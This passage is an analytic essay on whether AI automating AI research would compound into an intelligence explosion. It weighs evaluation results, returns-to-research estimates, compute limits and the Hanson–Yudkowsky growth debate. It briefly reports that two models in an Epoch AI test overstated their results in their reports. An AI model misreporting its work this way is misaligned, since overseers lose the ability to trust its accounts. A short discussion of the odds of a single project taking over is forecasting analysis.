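METR's other results suggest that this gap is real. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of its staff's job. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

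In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the step that matters most for improving the improver, which is inventing new training methods. It asked models to invent one as good as a recent human method they had not seen, and let each run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

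This is only one method, and laboratories now have stronger models. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering needed to build and run experiments on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

In these tests AI works alone, but in laboratories it works with experienced people. An agent that can't choose a good experiment is still very useful to a researcher who can. That would explain how AI could double the pace at Anthropic while failing Epoch's test. It also means that much of the current speed-up comes from better tools and more workers, and that people still supply most of what forecasters call research taste.

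### Do the gains compound?

A company can progress twice as fast without a runaway loop. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast but provided no further speedup, the company would make a decade of progress every year along the same curve as before. For the gains to compound, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner.

Forecasters often express this with a number called r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Capability here usually means efficiency, or how much work an AI system can do with the same chips. If r is 1.2, doubling cumulative research input makes the software about 2.3 times as capable (2^1.2).

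Let A be capability and R the cumulative research behind it. Then A is proportional to R^r, so R is proportional to A^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI systems do all the research, though, a doubling of A also doubles the research they can do in a month. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This assumes a fixed number of chips and no duplicated work. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

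| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 1.6 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.1 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. But even at an r of 0.8, the software would double ten times in about eight years, becoming about a thousand times as capable. An r of 1.2 produces no sudden jump at the threshold. Neither case looks much like the flat line or explosion that Yudkowsky expected in 2008.

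Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence on r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that it could well be above 1 for AI software. They relied partly on earlier estimates by Epoch AI's researchers of about 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their model gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in one year.

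That range is wide because nobody knows exactly what to count as research input. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings a year. If research input means the number of researchers, and that number doubles every year, r is 1.5. If it also includes computing power for experiments, and the combined input doubles twice a year, r is only 0.75. I chose the input growth rates only for illustration, but they put the same software progress on opposite sides of the threshold.

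Better data might not settle the question either. Forethought warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns can change later and a small error matters a lot near the threshold. It also expects each round to have a minimum length. It thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens the rounds, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once they can't get shorter, and finally level off.

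Cotra thinks that a simple extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. But she explains that it might not, because easier ideas are running out and AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old pace. One year of faster progress is consistent with either a strengthening feedback loop or a large boost that will fade.

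### The limit on computing power

The table assumes that AI labour is all that research needs. But researchers also need chips to test each new training method, and a million AI researchers with the same number of chips would have to wait to use them. OpenAI says that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks diminish.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used by its reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they moved enough of them onto the free chips to make up for about 85% of the drop.

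If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling AI labour on a fixed number of chips speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. With an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a doubling of efficiency halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold for r returns to 1. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if they have to test each idea on something close to the largest model they can train.

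In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test which case is more realistic. They found that labour could easily replace computing power when they measured computing power in the ordinary way, but could hardly replace it when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. They could not tell from the data which measure was right.

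Research on past progress gives some support to the pessimistic case. Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the efficiency gains they could explain came from a few changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Tests on small models would have understated the value of these changes. If future methods also help more as models get larger, AI researchers without more chips may struggle to recognise their best ideas, however many ideas they have.

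METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic can also keep adding chips, so METR's conclusion does not show whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips were fixed.

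### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the gains would compound for long even without a chip shortage. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence, and that the evidence is mostly against it. Ideas get harder to find, progress in one area runs into bottlenecks in others, and physical limits eventually stop any fast-growing process.

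One of his examples is the growing number of researchers it takes to double the density of computer chips. This example is weaker support than it looks, because Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.2 for chips corresponds to an r of 5, far above the threshold.

Thorstad also points to research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. He expects intelligence to behave similarly. Forethought's discussion of chess ratings provides a reply. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in points and exponentially in odds, and neither scale is the correct one.

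The reply rebuts an argument against an explosion but gives no reason to expect one. The feedback loop depends on how much AI research a system can do, which neither chess points nor odds measure.

Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. The measured acceleration at Anthropic covers about a year, while an intelligence explosion would require r to stay high through many doublings. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 after each doubling. If the first doubling takes four months, the third and fourth take about 3.3 months each, and the sixth takes 4.3. The acceleration would be brief and slight, yet the software would become 64 times as capable in less than two years.

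## Does a new kind of feedback make past transitions a poor guide?

Measurements of AI research can't yet show whether its gains will compound for long, so forecasters must decide how much weight to give earlier growth. Yudkowsky gave it little, because none of the earlier transitions had a strong feedback loop in which better minds produced still better ones. But AI could differ from those transitions in this important way and still turn out much like them.

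### The outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, while ignoring arguments about what makes the new case special. It works well for predicting when students will finish their homework. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work before, the students said one day before the deadline.

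In June 2008 Hanson argued for treating growth transitions the same way. He wrote that people usually justify ignoring the past by explaining why their own case is exceptional, as they did during the dotcom boom, and that readers should expect similar excuses about AI.

Yudkowsky replied that the homework forecast draws on many past cases that resemble the next one about as closely as they resemble each other. In *The Weak Inside View* he argued that the outside view fails when the underlying causes change. Moore's law had held for decades with human engineers doing the work. If minds that ran a million times faster took over, he expected progress to speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much.

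Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" answered that every useful comparison leaves out some details, and that the purpose determines which ones to leave out. For example, the weight of a hammer's head matters for driving nails, and its colour matters for decorating a wall. He thought the creation of machine minds was similar enough to the arrival of humans, farming and industry for the purpose of studying growth.

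Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected that using the word "singularity" for all four was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He compared two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates: noting that it killed other people, and knowing how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles. Only the second would help with a drinker whose body worked differently.

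Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky's own scenario was a sudden speed-up due to "an expanded growth feedback channel", in a system whose abilities depended mainly on its knowledge. Economists already had ways to model such systems. Their equations may well apply to AI, but the numbers in them are based on human researchers and may not be right for AI.

### Every transition was new

The strongest argument for the outside view is that each earlier transition also had something its predecessors lacked. Humans built up knowledge over generations far more than any other animal. Farmers controlled their food supply, and industry had engines and networks of specialists. Farming would still have been a useful guide to industry's effect on growth, even though it had no counterpart to engines. In Hanson's preferred series, farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 140-fold,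 so someone in 1700 who predicted another 250-fold jump would have been wrong by less than a factor of two.

That forecaster would also have had to know that a transition was coming. Hanson chose the events on his list because growth sped up. The list doesn't include other things that were new, such as writing, so it can't show which new things speed up growth.

Yudkowsky could also answer that AI may change what does the inventing, whereas farming and industry changed what people did. The only earlier transition that changed the inventor was the arrival of humans, and its jump is not really comparable with those of farming and industry. Past transitions show that a new feature doesn't always spoil a forecast, but they are not a good test of this one.

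### How much can three cases show?

The small number of cases is a bigger problem for Hanson. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected on LessWrong that a similar model relied on just two transitions in human history, and asked why a series of them should follow a simple formula. Ege Erdil, defending the model, replied that nobody can simply assume that present growth will continue either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some kind of model.

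A standard formula gives a rough idea of what so few cases can support. Suppose that the speed-ups are random draws, and that their logarithms follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, both estimated from n past cases. On the logarithmic scale, the next speed-up should fall 95% of the time within

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in estimating s. It is 4.3 for three cases and 12.7 for two. Applied to Hanson's preferred series, the formula gives these ranges:

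| Transitions used | Next speed-up | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, farming and industry | 40- to 760-fold | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| Farming and industry only | 0.5- to 68,000-fold | 49 minutes to 12 years |

Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of about two weeks looks fairly precise when the formula uses all three transitions, but if the doubtful one is left out, the formula can't rule out slower growth.

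The ratios also depend on which doubling times Hanson uses and what counts as a growth mode. In IEEE Spectrum he used the doubling times visible in the data, 900 years for farming and 15 for industry, which makes the jump to industry 60-fold instead of 140-fold. If the extra curve between farming and industry in his simple sum counts as a growth mode, the last three jumps are about 270-fold, 15-fold and 4-fold, and no longer look similar.

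Other people would choose different cases, a problem Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". The LessWrong user taw classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky would have compared it with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, both of which broke with everything before them. He pointed out that after the event, someone can always say that AI resembled whichever class turned out to fit.

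Hanson protested that he had done much more than extend a line through three points. He thought the useful question was how reliable each side's concepts had been in the past. Answering it would help to choose between reference classes, but his series would still have only three cases.

### Which way does novelty move the forecast?

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 90% chance that the next doubling time will be between three days and eight weeks, with 5% on either side. She then learns that AI has a feedback loop that earlier transitions lacked, so she gives the old pattern only half the weight and divides the other half equally among slower growth, growth within the old range and faster growth. The chances of a doubling time longer than eight weeks and of one shorter than three days each rise from 5% to about 19%, which widens her range but leaves its middle unchanged.

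She needs a reason to think the loop is strong if she is to favour faster growth. Yudkowsky gave one when he imagined engineers who think a million times faster, but that reason comes from their speed, not from the novelty of the feedback. An AI that could rewrite itself but thought slowly and found few improvements would be just as new, and might have little effect on growth.

A wider range still matters for planning, as a reader of *The Weak Inside View* pointed out in 2008. An economy that doubles once a year is four times as large after two years. If it is equally likely to double every six months or every two years, it will be either 16 times or twice as large, which averages to nine times. Uncertainty about the doubling time therefore raises the expected size of the economy.

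Which side gains more also depends on the forecaster's starting point. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that AI's capabilities are exploding, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4–5% more reasonable, a rate at which economies would double in 14 to 18 years. They criticise Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, for suggesting that economies might double in a year in the 2030s. Hanson's two-week doubling would be 26 times as fast, though he did not expect it so soon.

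Doubting that the past is a good guide mostly makes slower growth more plausible to someone who starts from Hanson's series, and faster growth more plausible to someone who expects the growth of recent decades to continue. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may differ more in such starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

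Some economists expect strong feedback. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist leading research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Moll and Imas, by contrast, think better AI will reach the economy only with long and variable delays. The explosion Korinek warns of and the delays Moll and Imas expect would both break from Hanson's pattern, in opposite directions.

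### Hanson's views since 2019

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, mainly because innovation usually consists of many small steps. If AI depended on a single discovery that takes 200 years on average, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year, including the next, but if it depended on thousands of small advances and researchers were no more than halfway there, it would almost certainly not arrive soon. He said that the best locomotives had improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and he thought that even AlphaGo was in line with the jumps of the previous 70 years.

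But small steps can come quickly, and AI's time horizons now double every few months. Hanson may have been right about the small steps, but his estimate of a century looks far too long.

In May 2022 Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that the latest AI systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement. He also noted that the best systems were only slightly ahead of their rivals, which made it less likely that one would suddenly leave the rest behind. He called this weak evidence, because he thought advanced AI was still far off. His claim about self-improvement is now out of date, since AI does much of the coding and experimental work of developing its successors. A reader had already suggested that AI tools were helping people to improve AI, which they called "human-assisted FOOM".

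The following March, Hanson restated his growth forecast in *AI risk, again* (2023). In passages quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he also predicted that the next transition would last about a decade and that another, to even faster growth, might follow within a year or two. He thought a decade was long enough for ordinary testing to reveal dangerous behaviour in AI.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson has no clear rule for when such extrapolation applies. Suppose someone asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. People would answer by working out the effects of the blast. The bomb would also wreck the economy in minutes, which no earlier economic transition did, but that is irrelevant to the question.

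Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating rates and only appealed to uncertainty. The critic answered that simple designs for extremely capable planners must exist, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. This might be a reason to expect such an AI eventually, but the critic gave no estimate of how fast one improvement would lead to the next. Hanson was right to ask for a rate, though the lack of a better estimate doesn't make his own reliable.

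Later that year, in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson said that for one AI project to suddenly take over, it would need an unusually large advance, in a technology that improves abilities broadly, and would have to keep that advance secret for a long time. He considered each of these rare. A commenter replied that self-improvement would make the first two go together. If each has a one in ten chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. If the first always brings the second, it is one in a hundred. Both figures are for a takeover by one project, and many projects could speed up growth together without such a takeover.

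### Did AI need to improve itself?

In 2022 two members of MIRI, Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, defended the institute's long interest in the subject. They said that MIRI had mainly used self-improvement to show that AI would eventually leave people far behind, at a time when many doubted it. In their view, AI had overtaken human culture in 2016, in the narrow field of Go, before it could improve itself, so the old argument had been too cautious. (That year's program had still learned from human games.)

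One reader disputed this history. Around 2006, the website of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, described a plan to build a self-improving AI. The reader concluded that recursive self-improvement had been central to how its members expected the future to go, not just a way to make a point about the limits of AI. Soares and Bensinger agreed that such an AI had been one of Yudkowsky's leading guesses before deep learning, and that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go.

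Their defence also weakens the argument about growth. If AI can surpass what people have built up over centuries, and do so without improving itself, then a sharp break with the past doesn't require a feedback loop through better minds. Yudkowsky's conclusion might still be right, but it would need a different argument.

### What deep learning showed

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review on LessWrong, compares the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 with what happened later and gives Hanson a slight lead. The table covers the review's main topics.

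| Topic | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built store of knowledge | Failure | Promise | Neural networks overtook it |
| The first machine intelligence | AI that people design | Software copies of brains, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |
| The source of progress | Mainly better algorithms | Mainly knowledge and computing power | Computing power mattered enormously |
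| Sharing between AI projects | Very difficult | Easier as designs become standard | Many projects use similar designs and share methods |
| Knowledge inherited from people | Largely replaceable | Very important | Essential for language models, unnecessary in Go |

Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. But the computing power used in AI training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, growing about 65,000-fold in all. Researchers in 2008 might have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips, as one reader suggested in Yudkowsky's defense, but they would soon have wanted the chips too.

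Readers also disputed the point about sharing. Companies mostly train new models from scratch, and two language models can't easily combine what they have learned unless they shared their early training. But a better training method can help many companies, and sharing methods matters most for whether growth spreads beyond one project.

Hanson's theory has problems that the score doesn't capture. He expected intelligence to require many specialised tools, and one reader thought this implied that a single large network trained on text could hardly work. Yudkowsky later said he had argued the opposite to Hanson at the time, giving the example that people design cars without a part of the brain for it. The reviewer searched the debate book for this example and could not find it.

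The review concludes that forecasters should prefer ideas that have already made successful predictions. This standard favours Hanson's economics of how inventions spread more than his growth forecast. He worked out the series of growth modes after all of its transitions had begun, so the series has never predicted one in advance.
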